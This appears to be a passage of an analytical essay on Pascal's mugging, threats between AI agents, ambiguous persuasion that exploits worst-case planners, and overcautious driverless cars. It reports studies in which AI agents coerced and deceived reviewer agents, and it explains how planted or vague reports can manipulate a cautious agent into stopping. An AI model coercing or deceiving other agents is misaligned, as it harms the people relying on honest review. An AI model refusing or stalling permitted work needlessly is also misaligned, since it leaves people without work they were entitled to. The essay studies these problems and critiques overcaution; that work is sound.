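Paying can be a bad policy even if it looks sensible for a single threat. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that if an agent took such threats seriously, anyone could control it just by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers, and that news of this would spread.

In the running example, suppose an agent known to refuse receives one threat a year, with a worst-case loss of 100. If a reputation for paying attracts more than ten demands a year, each for 10, the agent would do better to refuse them all. A mugger who knew how the agent decides would ask for 99, and paying would then be worse than refusing if it attracted even two demands a year.

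The argument weakens as the threatened loss grows. If the stranger threatened a loss of a billion, the worst case would be 100,000, and a reputation for paying would have to attract more than 10,000 demands of 10 before paying became the worse policy. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who makes threats without knowing or caring how the agent usually responds. Finally, a worst-case planner that considers each threat separately will pay every time, so the agent has to compare whole policies and include hypotheses in which its policy affects how many threats it receives.

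An AI might also respond to such a threat by trying to change its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale. The AI would give in even if it thought the threat had only a one in a trillion chance of being credible. It might therefore want to rewrite its utility function so that giving in was no longer the best choice.

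An agent that always refuses to give in to threats protects its owner from bluffers, but the owner may be harmed when a threat is real. Surrogate goals are meant to reduce that danger. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business. Bob could have told his AI agent beforehand to treat the rival burning $100 as equally bad. Threatening to burn the money would then be as likely to work as threatening to buy the adverts, and if the agent refused and the rival carried out the threat, Bob would not be harmed.

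### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow such an instruction. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had three versions, one with an ordinary threat, one with a threat to burn money and one with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models answered each version 20 times.

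A simple instruction to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training on examples made the models give in to money-burning threats about as often as to ordinary ones. So did using separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one and respond to the rewritten version.

In the preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few pointless threats in training, because people seldom threaten to do something unless they have reason to think the victim would mind. These models were easy to manipulate, but worst-case planning doesn't explain it, because a worst-case planner would ignore a threat whose worst outcome is harmless, such as the pizzas.

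To get more varied and sensible behaviour, the researchers wrote a long prompt telling the models to maximise expected utility and to ignore threats that were silly or not credible, such as a deluded person threatening to kill an immortal being. The main results therefore show how models respond to threats after being given detailed instructions. The models are also old, as the researchers did their additional training on GPT-3.5 in April 2024.

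A second study, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and put more pressure on them. One AI agent tried to get another, the reviewer, to approve a data-protection proposal, computer code or a scientific report that broke the rules. When instructed to coerce the reviewer, the first agent had tools for carrying out its threats. In the data-protection task, for example, it could file a bad performance record against the reviewer or report the project's human leader to the personnel department. The reviewer saw alerts when this happened, so the threats were credible. Three models played the reviewer, and each combination of models and scenario ran 100 times with the instruction to coerce and 100 times without it.

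Across the three tasks, instructing an agent to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. Coercion had no detectable effect on the data-protection reviews but raised approvals by 13.9 points in code review and 8.6 in the review of the scientific report. The average was small partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs.

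Even these increases may not be due to the threats. An agent told to coerce could keep trying after a rejection, while the ordinary runs ended with the reviewer's first decision. Coercing agents also argued their case, and 42 per cent of the coercion transcripts contained a false claim. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these tasks, got approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98 per cent of its runs.

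The reviewers' messages also suggest that they mostly set the threats aside. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said it had no bearing on their decision in 77 per cent. None of the approval messages that mentioned a threat gave it as a reason for approving. Smith and colleagues note that the arguments may instead have given reviewers a way to yield without appearing to back down.

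Coercion had larger effects when two agents were negotiating the time of a meeting as equals. The coercing agent got its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, against 2.7 per cent when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the coercion runs ended with no meeting, often because the coercing agent rejected the other's compromise. These runs also allowed fewer messages, which may have increased the failures. The reviewers had written rules to rely on and the negotiators did not, which may partly explain the difference.

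Neither study shows whether a language model would fall for Pascal's mugging. The threats in the reviews were credible and fairly small, and the pizza threats were harmless. Neither team raised the claimed harm from thousands of dollars to trillions while keeping the evidence for the threat the same, and neither compared threats with promises of equal size. They also didn't train any model to plan for the worst case. Smith and colleagues used models as their developers had released them, and Oesterheld and colleagues asked theirs to maximise expected utility.

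## Why a worst-case reader can be moved by bad or vague reports

Pascal's mugger has to threaten something enormous because almost nobody believes him. Planting a false report is easier, since it looks like ordinary information and the reader often can't tell how reliable it is. A worst-case planner assumes whatever level of reliability is worst for the option it is considering, so it gives bad news more weight than good news. A sender can sometimes even change its mind with messages that contain no information. Economists have proved both results for idealised readers, and have also shown that the reader is much harder to exploit if it decides how to respond to each possible message before seeing one.

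### Bad news counts as reliable and good news as doubtful

In *Ambiguity, Information Quality and Asset Pricing* (a 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2008), Epstein and Schneider studied investors who don't know how accurate their news is. They began with a bet on an urn, as Ellsberg did, but their player is unsure how accurate the evidence is.

Someone tosses a fair coin and adds a black ball to an urn for heads or a white ball for tails. The urn also holds other balls, half black and half white. A player draws one ball, sees that it is black, and may then bet on the colour of the ball added after the toss. If there are four other balls, the chance that the added ball is black rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If the player knows only that there are either two or six other balls, the chance is either 2/3 or 4/7.

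A worst-case player values a $1 bet on black at 57 cents, as if there were six other balls, and a $1 bet on white at 33 cents, as if there were two. Before the draw each bet was worth 50 cents. The player has learned something about the coin, yet the separate values of the two bets now add up to only 90 cents.

The same thing happens with measurements. Suppose an agent is considering an option of unknown quality, and its prior for the quality is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each report gives the true quality plus random noise. The agent knows only that the variance of the noise, v, lies between 0.25 and 4. After a report of s, Bayes' rule gives an estimated quality of

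s/(1 + v).

The agent therefore multiplies the report by 0.8 if it assumes the report is as reliable as possible, and by 0.2 if it assumes the report is as unreliable as possible. It uses the lower estimate, so a report of −1 moves its estimate to −0.8, but a report of +1 moves it only to +0.2.

With several reports, Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, 1/v, which here lies between 0.25 and 4. The estimate is the weighted sum of the reports divided by 1 plus the sum of the weights. With one report of −1 and one of +1, the lowest possible estimate is (0.25 − 4)/(1 + 0.25 + 4), or about −0.71. The table compares this agent with one that knows the variance is 1.

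| Reports received | Worst-case estimate | Estimate with known variance |
|---|---|---|
| One of −1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| One of +1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One of −1, one of +1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| One of −1, four of +1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of −1, sixteen of +1 | 0 | 0.83 |

A single planted report can thus cancel sixteen honest ones. Sixteen is the ratio of the highest variance to the lowest, so narrowing the range of variances to between 0.5 and 2 would reduce the number to four. The result also requires the agent to treat each report as having its own unknown reliability, as Epstein and Schneider's investors do. If the agent knew that all its reports were equally reliable, one good report would cancel one bad one.

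It can take fewer good reports to reverse a decision. Suppose the option is worth 0.6 plus its quality, and the agent has a safe fallback worth 0. After one report of −1, the agent values the option at −0.2 and gives it up. Three reports of +1 are then enough for the agent to choose it again. The agent that knows the variance would have valued the option at 0.1 after the bad report and kept it.

Whether news is bad depends on the option being considered. An agent that would profit from low quality would treat the report of −1 as good news and multiply it by only 0.2. It is therefore easier to use planted evidence to push a worst-case reader towards a safe fallback than to draw it into a gamble, just as threats work on it better than promises.

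Because the agent updates separately for each variance, it also ignores the evidence a report gives about how noisy its source is. The infra-Bayesian update would use that evidence. A report of −10 is about five trillion times as probable with a noise variance of 4 as with a variance of 0.25, yet the agent's estimate falls to −8.

Epstein and Schneider used their model to explain American share prices after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Prices dropped when the market reopened on 17 September, fell further over the following week and then gradually recovered, although the economy had not changed in any lasting way. If investors had known their news was accurate, only an improbable run of bad news could have pushed prices so low, and if they had known it was inaccurate, they would hardly have reacted. Less extreme news could have caused the slide if investors took bad news especially seriously,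 though one episode is weak evidence that they did.

In this model, investors also value an asset less before unclear news arrives. Suppose an investor must hold an asset whose value is the uncertain quality in the example. The investor values it at 0 if no report is coming. If one is coming, the valuation immediately falls to about −0.54, because the investor expects to take a bad report more seriously than a good one. Someone could therefore lower the valuation just by announcing that a report of doubtful quality is coming.

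### A message that reveals nothing but changes the decision

A sender may not need bad news to move a worst-case reader. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) studies a sender who wants a receiver to take a particular action. In the standard theory of persuasion, the sender commits to a rule that links messages to the truth, such as the design of a drug trial, and the receiver knows the rule. In this paper, the sender can leave the rule ambiguous.

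In their main example, a drug company wants a doctor to prescribe its product instead of a cheaper generic. Suppose the doctor values the company's drug at 6 after accounting for its price. The generic is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and she gives it an 80 per cent chance of working. Its expected value is 8, so she prescribes the generic.

If the doctor understands the trial, the company can win at most half of her prescriptions. The company's best trial always fails a generic that doesn't work, and fails one that does work 37.5 per cent of the time. The generic then fails half the time, and after a failure it still has a 60 per cent chance of working. At that point both drugs are worth 6 to her, and the theory assumes that she breaks the tie in the company's favour.

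The company can do better with a perfectly accurate trial whose result it reports in code. The report is either A or B, and the code determines which letter means that the generic works. A third party selects the code by drawing from an urn of unknown composition, so neither the company nor the doctor can put odds on it. When the doctor reads A, the generic is worth 10 under one code and 0 under the other. She judges it by its lowest value, so she prescribes the company's drug. She does the same when she reads B, so the company wins every prescription without telling her anything about the generic.

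An expected-utility doctor who believed the codes were equally likely would still think the generic had an 80 per cent chance of working, and would prescribe it. For the worst-case doctor, either message widens the probability from exactly 80 per cent to a range of 0 to 100 per cent, an effect statisticians call dilation.

The worst-case doctor has also abandoned her own best plan. Before reading the report, she could have compared the average value of each plan under the two codes:

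| Plan | If A means the generic works | If B means the generic works | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic after either message | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Company's drug after either message | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Generic after A, company's drug after B | 9.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The doctor's best plan under the maxmin rule is to prescribe the generic whatever the message. But she switches to the drug worth 6 after reading any message, so she would do better not to read the report. Her choices are dynamically inconsistent, because she drops her plan after learning something she knew she might learn.

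Beauchêne and colleagues proved that a sender can always succeed in this way if the action it most wants is also the receiver's safest, meaning the one with the best worst-case payoff. The safest action for a cautious AI agent may well be to stop, refuse or hand the decision to a person. A saboteur who wanted the agent to stop working would then be in the same position as the drug company. The result does not show that someone who wants the agent to take a risk could always succeed too.

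### Using synonyms

The drug company wins whichever code the third party selects. In other cases, the ambiguity that sways the receiver also makes the sender unsure of its own success, so a sender that plans for the worst case may see no advantage in being ambiguous. Beauchêne and colleagues solve this problem with synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of probabilities.

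Their example has three drugs: a generic, the company's old drug and its new drug. The new drug is either effective or not, with equal probability. The payoffs are:

| Drug prescribed | Doctor's payoff if the new drug is effective | Doctor's payoff if it is not | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Old | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The doctor prescribes the new drug if its chance of being effective is at least 75 per cent, and the generic if the chance is below 25 per cent. Otherwise she prescribes the old drug. The company has two tests available, and the construction works as follows:

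1. A mild test gives a good result half the time. A good result raises the new drug's chance to 75 per cent and a poor one lowers it to 25 per cent, so the doctor never prescribes the generic. The company's average payoff is 0.5, the best it can do with a test the doctor understands.
2. A sharp test gives a good result two thirds of the time, which also raises the chance to 75 per cent. But a poor result shows that the new drug is not effective, and the doctor prescribes the generic. The company averages only about 0.33.
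3. Now suppose nobody knows which test the laboratory ran. After a poor result, the new drug's chance is either 0 or 25 per cent. The generic's lowest value is 2, the same as the old drug's, and the doctor again breaks the tie in the company's favour. The company averages 0.67 if the test was sharp and 0.5 if it was mild. Since the company also plans for the worst case, it counts this as 0.5 and sees no gain.
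4. The laboratory therefore runs the sharp test 90 per cent of the time. It describes the results of one test as "strong" or "weak" and those of the other as "firm" or "faint", and nobody knows which pair of words goes with which test.

The synonyms leave the doctor uncertain. Whether she reads "weak" or "faint", she still has to consider both 0 and 25 per cent, so she prescribes the old drug. But the company is no longer uncertain, because it now averages 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.65, whichever words belong to the sharp test. It can get as close as it likes to 0.67 by running the sharp test even more often.

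They also make the doctor dynamically inconsistent. Before reading anything, she knows that most poor results will come from the sharp test. If she planned to prescribe the generic after either "weak" or "faint", she would average 2.3 whichever words went with the sharp test. But once she reads either word, she worries that it might belong to the mild test, so she prescribes the old drug and averages 2.

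A reader can't fully protect itself by refusing to read such reports. Beauchêne and colleagues show that a sender can often mix ambiguous messages with informative ones so that the receiver still benefits on average from listening. The sender can do this whenever it can gain from ambiguity and its best unambiguous messages would have left the receiver better off than not listening.

### Deciding before reading

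In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Cheng (2025) changed one feature of the game. The receiver learns how the sender will generate messages, then commits to an action for every possible message. Cheng proved that if both sides use the maxmin rule, the sender never does better with ambiguous messages than with ordinary ones.

The proof starts from the set of rules that might be generating the messages. A minimax theorem shows that the receiver's best plan against the whole set is also a best plan against one particular rule in it. If the sender announced that rule alone, the receiver could act the same way. A sender that judges the set by its worst member can't value the set above this one rule, so it gains nothing from the ambiguity.

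In the two-drug example, a doctor who kept to her plan would always prescribe the generic. The company would then get no prescriptions with its coded report, but would get half of them with an ordinary trial. People may behave more like this doctor than like the one who changes her mind. Cheng cites a laboratory experiment by Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva, published in 2023, in which subjects faced a similar choice between a safe option and an uncertain one. Most chose the action that was best when judged in advance.

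Deciding in advance also makes the agent less sensitive to bad news. When the option is worth 0.6 plus its quality and the fallback is worth 0, an agent that decides after reading a single report gives up the option if the report is below −0.75. If the agent instead uses the maxmin rule to choose a cut-off before reading, comparing each cut-off's average results over all the reports it might receive, it gives up the option only if the report is below about −2.6.

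| Agent's policy | Lowest average result |
|---|---|
| Read, then decide | 0.547 |
| Ignore the report | 0.600 |
| Use a cut-off of −2.6 | 0.617 |

Judged before the report arrives, reading it and then deciding is worse than ignoring it. The cut-off doesn't protect the agent from a liar, who could report −3. Persuasion theory leaves out such lies because it assumes the sender generates messages by the announced rule or set of rules, but real planted evidence can be false as well as vague.

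An agent can also become consistent by being more pessimistic, but this protects it less. Epstein and Schneider's investors are dynamically consistent only because they already assume the worst before the news arrives. According to Cheng, Marieke Pahlke obtained a similar result for persuasion. Her receiver suspects that the choice of message rule may be linked to the truth. This suspicion makes the receiver's choices after reading consistent with its plan, but the sender still gains as much as in Beauchêne and colleagues' version. To resist vague messages, an agent therefore has to keep to its plan without adding such suspicions to its hypothesis set.

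Cheng mentions several ways for a receiver to bind itself, including signing a contract, using an updating rule that preserves its plans, and programming an algorithm to act for it. An algorithm seems to suit an AI agent whose inputs take a few known forms, such as alarm codes from a machine. Writing one for an agent that reads arbitrary web pages would be much harder, since nobody can list every message the agent might find.

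The no-gain theorem has limits. Cheng first extended it to players who have ambiguous beliefs about the truth before any message arrives. Later that year, Cheng (2025) explained in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* that the original argument doesn't carry over directly to that case, and proved the result only for two possible states of the world and two actions. The theorem also fails if the sender doesn't plan for the worst case.

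### When vagueness helps both sides

*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2026) studies senders who are less averse to ambiguity than a worst-case planner. The receiver keeps to its plan, and in most of the paper it isn't a pure worst-case planner either. It gives extra weight to the message rules under which it would do badly, but still considers the others.

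In their example, a regulator designs a stress test for banks and an investor chooses among three investments. The banks are equally likely to be healthy or unhealthy. The investments are called growth, defensive and speculative here, and each cell gives the regulator's payoff and then the investor's:

| Investment | Banks healthy | Banks unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| Defensive | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
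| Speculative | −4, −4 | −4, 2 |

The investor speculates if the banks have less than a 20 per cent chance of being healthy, so a fully informative test would lead to speculation whenever they were unhealthy. The regulator's best ordinary test gives a good result for only three quarters of healthy banks, and a neutral result for the rest and for all unhealthy ones. After a neutral result, the chance of health is exactly 20 per cent, which is just high enough to keep the investor in the defensive investment. With this test, the investor and the regulator each get an average payoff of 1.25.

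This test is equivalent to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of a fully informative test and a 25 per cent chance of an uninformative test that always gives a neutral result. If the investor follows the recommendations, both sides average 1.5 under the informative test and 0.5 under the uninformative one. If the regulator makes it ambiguous which test is in use, an ambiguity-averse investor acts as if the uninformative test were more likely than its best estimate. The regulator can therefore use the informative test more than 75 per cent of the time without causing speculation.

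The gain may be small. Cheng and colleagues consider an investor who scores each test by the square root of its average payoff plus 4. For this investor, the regulator can raise the share of informative tests to about 77 per cent. A regulator that is neutral towards ambiguity then averages about 1.27, and the investor values the arrangement at about 1.26, so both do better than with the ordinary test.

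The sender can gain from ambiguity only if some ordinary message rule that the receiver would obey splits into two rules that the sender and receiver rank in the same order. Cheng and colleagues prove that this never happens when the receiver has only two actions. With two actions, a receiver that doesn't act in its own best interest must either ignore the message or do the opposite of what would help it, so better information can't make up for the mistake. This means that if an agent only has to proceed or stop, and it keeps to its plan, ambiguous messages can't influence it more than ordinary ones.

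When the receiver has three or more actions to choose from, the sender can often gain from ambiguity. Cheng and colleagues identify a class of games, including some in which a seller offers several products, where a sender that is neutral towards ambiguity gains from it for almost all payoffs. A pure worst-case receiver does less well against such a sender, which can get close to its best possible result while leaving the receiver no benefit from the communication.

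### Do language models dislike unknown odds?

These theorems describe readers with explicit sets of probabilities. Whether they apply to language models depends partly on whether the models are averse to ambiguity, which researchers have begun to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and one with unknown odds. Models that reason before answering showed near-complete ambiguity aversion. Qwen3-4B, the small open model studied most closely, showed substantial ambiguity aversion even with neutral wording. When the odds were given, it chose almost exactly by expected value.

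Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule predicts this pattern. But a model that maximised expected value could also show it, if it was indifferent between the two bets and broke ties in favour of the more familiar one.

Newer models tend to choose cautiously when two options have equal expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports experiments in which models chose between a gamble with known odds and a sure payment. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most of the models tested took the gamble only 11 to 38 per cent of the time. An urn test with equal prizes may therefore detect only a mild preference for whatever seems safer.

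A better test would keep raising the prize on the unknown bet. A model that was only breaking ties would switch as soon as that bet paid slightly more, while a worst-case planner would need a larger increase or might never switch. If it did switch, the prize at that point would measure its pessimism.

Ambiguity aversion may also change as models improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked older models from four companies classic psychology questions, including Ellsberg's. The larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of these six questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. The more advanced models were also more rational on questions about beliefs, such as how to update on evidence, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. A model could therefore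 dislike unknown odds and still weigh good and bad news evenly. Telling the models to act as rational investors who maximise expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational.

A prompt's wording can also change how cautious a model is without giving it new evidence. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to adopt a fearful state of mind, it almost stopped gambling, even when the odds were known and favourable. Prompting it to feel sad increased its ambiguity aversion, but adding a "sadness" signal directly to its internal activity reduced that aversion. Frightening language from an attacker might therefore produce the behaviour that Epstein and Schneider describe, but for a different reason.

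An urn test contains no reports, so it can't show how a model handles reports that may be unreliable. To test for Epstein and Schneider's asymmetry, researchers could give a model equally strong good and bad reports from sources of unknown quality and count how many good ones it needs to offset one bad one. To test for dynamic inconsistency, they could ask the model what it would do after each possible report, then send one and see whether it does what it said. Until someone runs such tests, the urn results show only that these weaknesses are plausible in language models.

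## Driverless cars stopped by harmless objects

Nobody has yet given language models these tests, but researchers have tested driving software for excessive caution. In 2022 a team in California found that cardboard boxes beside an empty lane could make a simulated car stop and never move again. People have also used traffic cones to immobilise robotaxis on real streets. Some cars stop because they are pessimistic and leave too much room for error, but others stop because they follow a faulty rule about which objects matter.

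### How a cautious robot runs out of paths

Suppose a robot in a corridor will pass a pedestrian in two seconds, and she can step sideways at up to 1.4 metres a second. By then she could have moved up to 2.8 metres to either side. If the corridor is five metres wide and she is in the middle, she could reach either wall, so every path past her goes through somewhere she might be. A robot that guards against all her possible movements therefore stops.

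In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or swerves needlessly. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that in a crowd, the cautious predictions for each person add up until they cover every gap.

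The robot rejects every path because it checks each one separately against the pedestrian movement that would be worst for that path. No single movement would block all the paths, because the pedestrian can be in only one place at a time. The robot treats standing still as safe, although she could walk into a stationary robot too.

More precise predictions don't fully solve the problem. Trautman points out that a robot could know exactly where everyone was heading and still find no way past people walking shoulder to shoulder, because it would not expect them to make room, though real pedestrians usually do. One of his robots hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes a similar mistake, in which a robot gives way to a single pedestrian at a door wide enough for both.

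Trautman compared several planners in 488 robot runs through a university dining hall. A planner built on the assumption that people would not cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner, which did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. That assumption was false, and an expected-utility planner that used it could freeze too.

### Searching for objects that shouldn't matter

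*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of how someone could exploit overcautious driving software. It examines behavioural planning, the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. The imagined attacker could only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or a normally driven car. The attacker could not tamper with the victim's car. Nor could they block its path, since a car should stop for something in its way.

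To tell needless stops from sensible ones, Wan and colleagues wrote rules called planning invariants. Each one specifies a driving situation, the conditions that nearby objects must meet, and what the car should then do. For example, if a car is following a lane and every stationary object is completely outside it, the car should keep going. They wrote eight of these, covering situations from lane changes to parking, and built a program called PlanFuzz to search for violations:

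1. The program takes a moment from a recorded drive and adds objects at random.
2. It moves any object that breaks the invariant's conditions. A box in the lane, for instance, goes to the roadside.
3. It runs the planner and measures how close the code came to the unwanted decision. On a narrow road, this might depend on how much wider the free space was than the car.
4. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies and combines them, and tries again.

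Wan and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, developed by the Chinese company Baidu, and one of Autoware. Both are open-source systems that can drive real cars. Starting from 40 simulated drives, PlanFuzz found nine faults, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each one, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

| Situation | Harmless object | What the car did | Cause |
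|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane (one fault in each system) | Objects beside the lane | Stopped permanently | Safety margin too wide |
| Following a lane (Autoware) | Vehicles in other lanes | Braked hard | Safety margin too wide |
| Changing lanes (Apollo) | Car following behind | Gave up the lane change | Treated the follower as being in the other lane |
| Passing a parked vehicle (Apollo) | Stationary object in front of that vehicle | Stopped permanently | Mistook them for a traffic queue |
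| Passing a parked vehicle (Apollo) | Objects off the road | Stopped permanently | Coding error |
| Traffic lights (Apollo) | Pedestrian standing off the road | Stopped permanently | Treated the pedestrian as blocking the way |
| Traffic lights (Apollo) | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Braked hard, and might stop permanently | Treated the pedestrian as approaching |
| Stop sign (Apollo) | Parked bicycles | Stopped permanently | Treated them as traffic with priority |

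In a full simulation, the Autoware car stopped about ten metres short of boxes that were well clear of the lane. It was still there half an hour later, and a check of the code confirmed that it would never move. The Apollo car waited at an otherwise empty junction for parked bicycles to go first. Apollo had time limits meant to end such waits, but the researchers found a way to defeat them.

The researchers also drove a sensor-equipped car by hand past a box and a bin in a car park, then ran the recordings through Autoware. The software produced a decision to stop for every frame. This suggests that the fault is not limited to the simulator, but the researchers did not let Autoware drive a real car, nor did they test any company's private robotaxi software.

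### How much of the fault is pessimism?

Wan and colleagues blame one fault on a coding error and the other eight on overly conservative settings or rules. Both systems follow programmed rules rather than calculating a worst case, but their safety margins have a similar effect. Apollo kept 0.4 metres clear of each stationary object. With objects just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, that left 1.9 metres for a car 2.11 metres wide, so Apollo treated an empty lane as blocked. Autoware's margin was three times as wide.

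A margin like this works as a small hypothesis set. It allows for the car or the object being slightly off its estimated position, and its width sets the pessimism level. The rule ignores how likely contact is and how little harm it would do at walking pace. Three of the nine faults came from margins, and those three are the closest to worst-case planning.

Some of the other faults come more from badly drawn rules than from worst-case planning. Apollo braked for a pedestrian near a crossing if the pedestrian was getting closer to the car. But someone who has finished crossing and is walking away along the road may also be getting closer to the car. An expected-utility planner that used the same test to predict who was about to cross would also brake for that person.

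The parked bicycles involve both problems. Apollo used such a large distance to decide which bicycles were in a lane that it included some at the roadside. It then treated them as traffic that had arrived first, without checking whether they had riders. A shorter distance would exclude the roadside bicycles, but the software also needs to tell a parked bicycle from one waiting to go.

Narrower margins might prevent needless stops but also cause more collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest making the margin depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room. That would let the car creep past a box instead of either driving normally or stopping permanently.

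Later tests also found cars that stopped for reasons unrelated to caution. In one case from *SafePlanner* (2026), a failed lane change near a stop sign made the software clear its planning history, and the car never set off again. Learned driving systems can also stall. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) proposes counting their needless stops by comparing the car's progress with a human driver's.

The same system can also be too cautious about one hazard and not cautious enough about another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a newer Autoware system, with a stopped car partly blocking its lane. It drove past without touching the car in 84 of 252 runs and stopped in the other 168, nearly always more than five metres away. The testers regarded one to three metres as normal. Yet in most of the collisions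 in another part of the tests, it reacted within 1.5 seconds but barely braked. Making it more cautious or less cautious in every situation would worsen one of these problems.

### Robotaxis stopped on the street

In 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco. KQED reported that a car would not move until someone removed the cone, and that the group had stopped cars this way dozens of times within a few months. According to Fortune (2023), a video promoting the "Week of Cone" spread shortly before regulators were due to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services.

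By late November 2026, a man in Denver had used a similar method more than 30 times, trapping Waymo cars behind cones and throwing eggs at them, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) explains that he first pulled his own car in front of the robotaxi, then set out the cones, which Waymo's software treats as marking areas it must not enter. His motive is unknown, though his car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor. Waymo put its total cost at about $2,000, and prosecutors did not charge him because they saw no damage.

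These incidents show that bystanders can easily manipulate robotaxis, but they differ from the faults PlanFuzz found because a human driver would also stop for a car in front or a row of cones. The human could then get out and move the cones, while an empty robotaxi has to wait for help, which may not work quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that was stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that were not blocking the road. It called for remote assistance twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come.

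Other drivers can exploit a driverless car's caution without putting an object in its way. Waymo's cars once had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their caution. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said robotaxis were overly cautious and that other vehicles easily cut in front of them. One rider remembered seeing a robotaxi stand still for more than 30 minutes.

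Waymo's cars have also ignored real obstacles. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger recalled that his car drove through the cones at roadworks and then sped up. Woodard's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (2026) describes another that tried to get round police cars holding back traffic. Excessive caution alone can't explain why the cars would stop for a prankster's cones but drive through a road crew's.

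### When a stop is worth it

Developers have a good reason to err towards stopping. Suppose hitting someone is 100,000 times as bad as making a short stop. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 100,000. If only one stop in 1,000 prevents a collision, the stops still prevent 100 times as much harm as they cause, even though the other 999 are needless. An expected-utility planner would therefore choose to make these stops without planning for the worst case.

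Developers also have commercial reasons for caution. Wan and colleagues note that a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits and force a company to suspend or sell its business. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in 2023, officials suspended the company's licence (Fortune, 2024). Needless stops have rarely had such serious consequences for companies.

The industry's usual fallback is the "minimal risk condition", in which a car that can't continue safely slows down, pulls over or stops. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, agree that this makes sense when, for example, a sensor breaks down. But it works only if everyone else can cope with a stationary car, and stopping can be as harmful as a collision when the car blocks emergency responders. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting that had killed three people. It blocked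 an emergency medical vehicle until first responders moved it out of the way.

*Vision and Language* (2026) notes that sudden stops can also cause rear-end crashes. A stationary car may also put its passenger in danger. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) describes a man who spent about ten minutes inside a stuck Waymo while two people attacked it and shattered the windscreen. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

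Stopping does more harm when many cars do it at once. Cars that share the same software are likely to have trouble with the same unfamiliar situation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights and caused gridlock. On 4 July 2026 they blocked key streets after the city's fireworks. Caution was not the only reason, since some had run out of battery while idling in the jam, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

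Stopping is hardest to justify when the wait has no end. A short wait is useful if a pedestrian may move on or a remote operator may provide better information. But a box at the roadside is just as dangerous to pass after half an hour as after ten seconds, so if the car will have to pass it eventually, waiting only adds delay. A planner should therefore compare driving on with creeping past, reversing or calling for help, and should count each further minute of waiting as a disadvantage.

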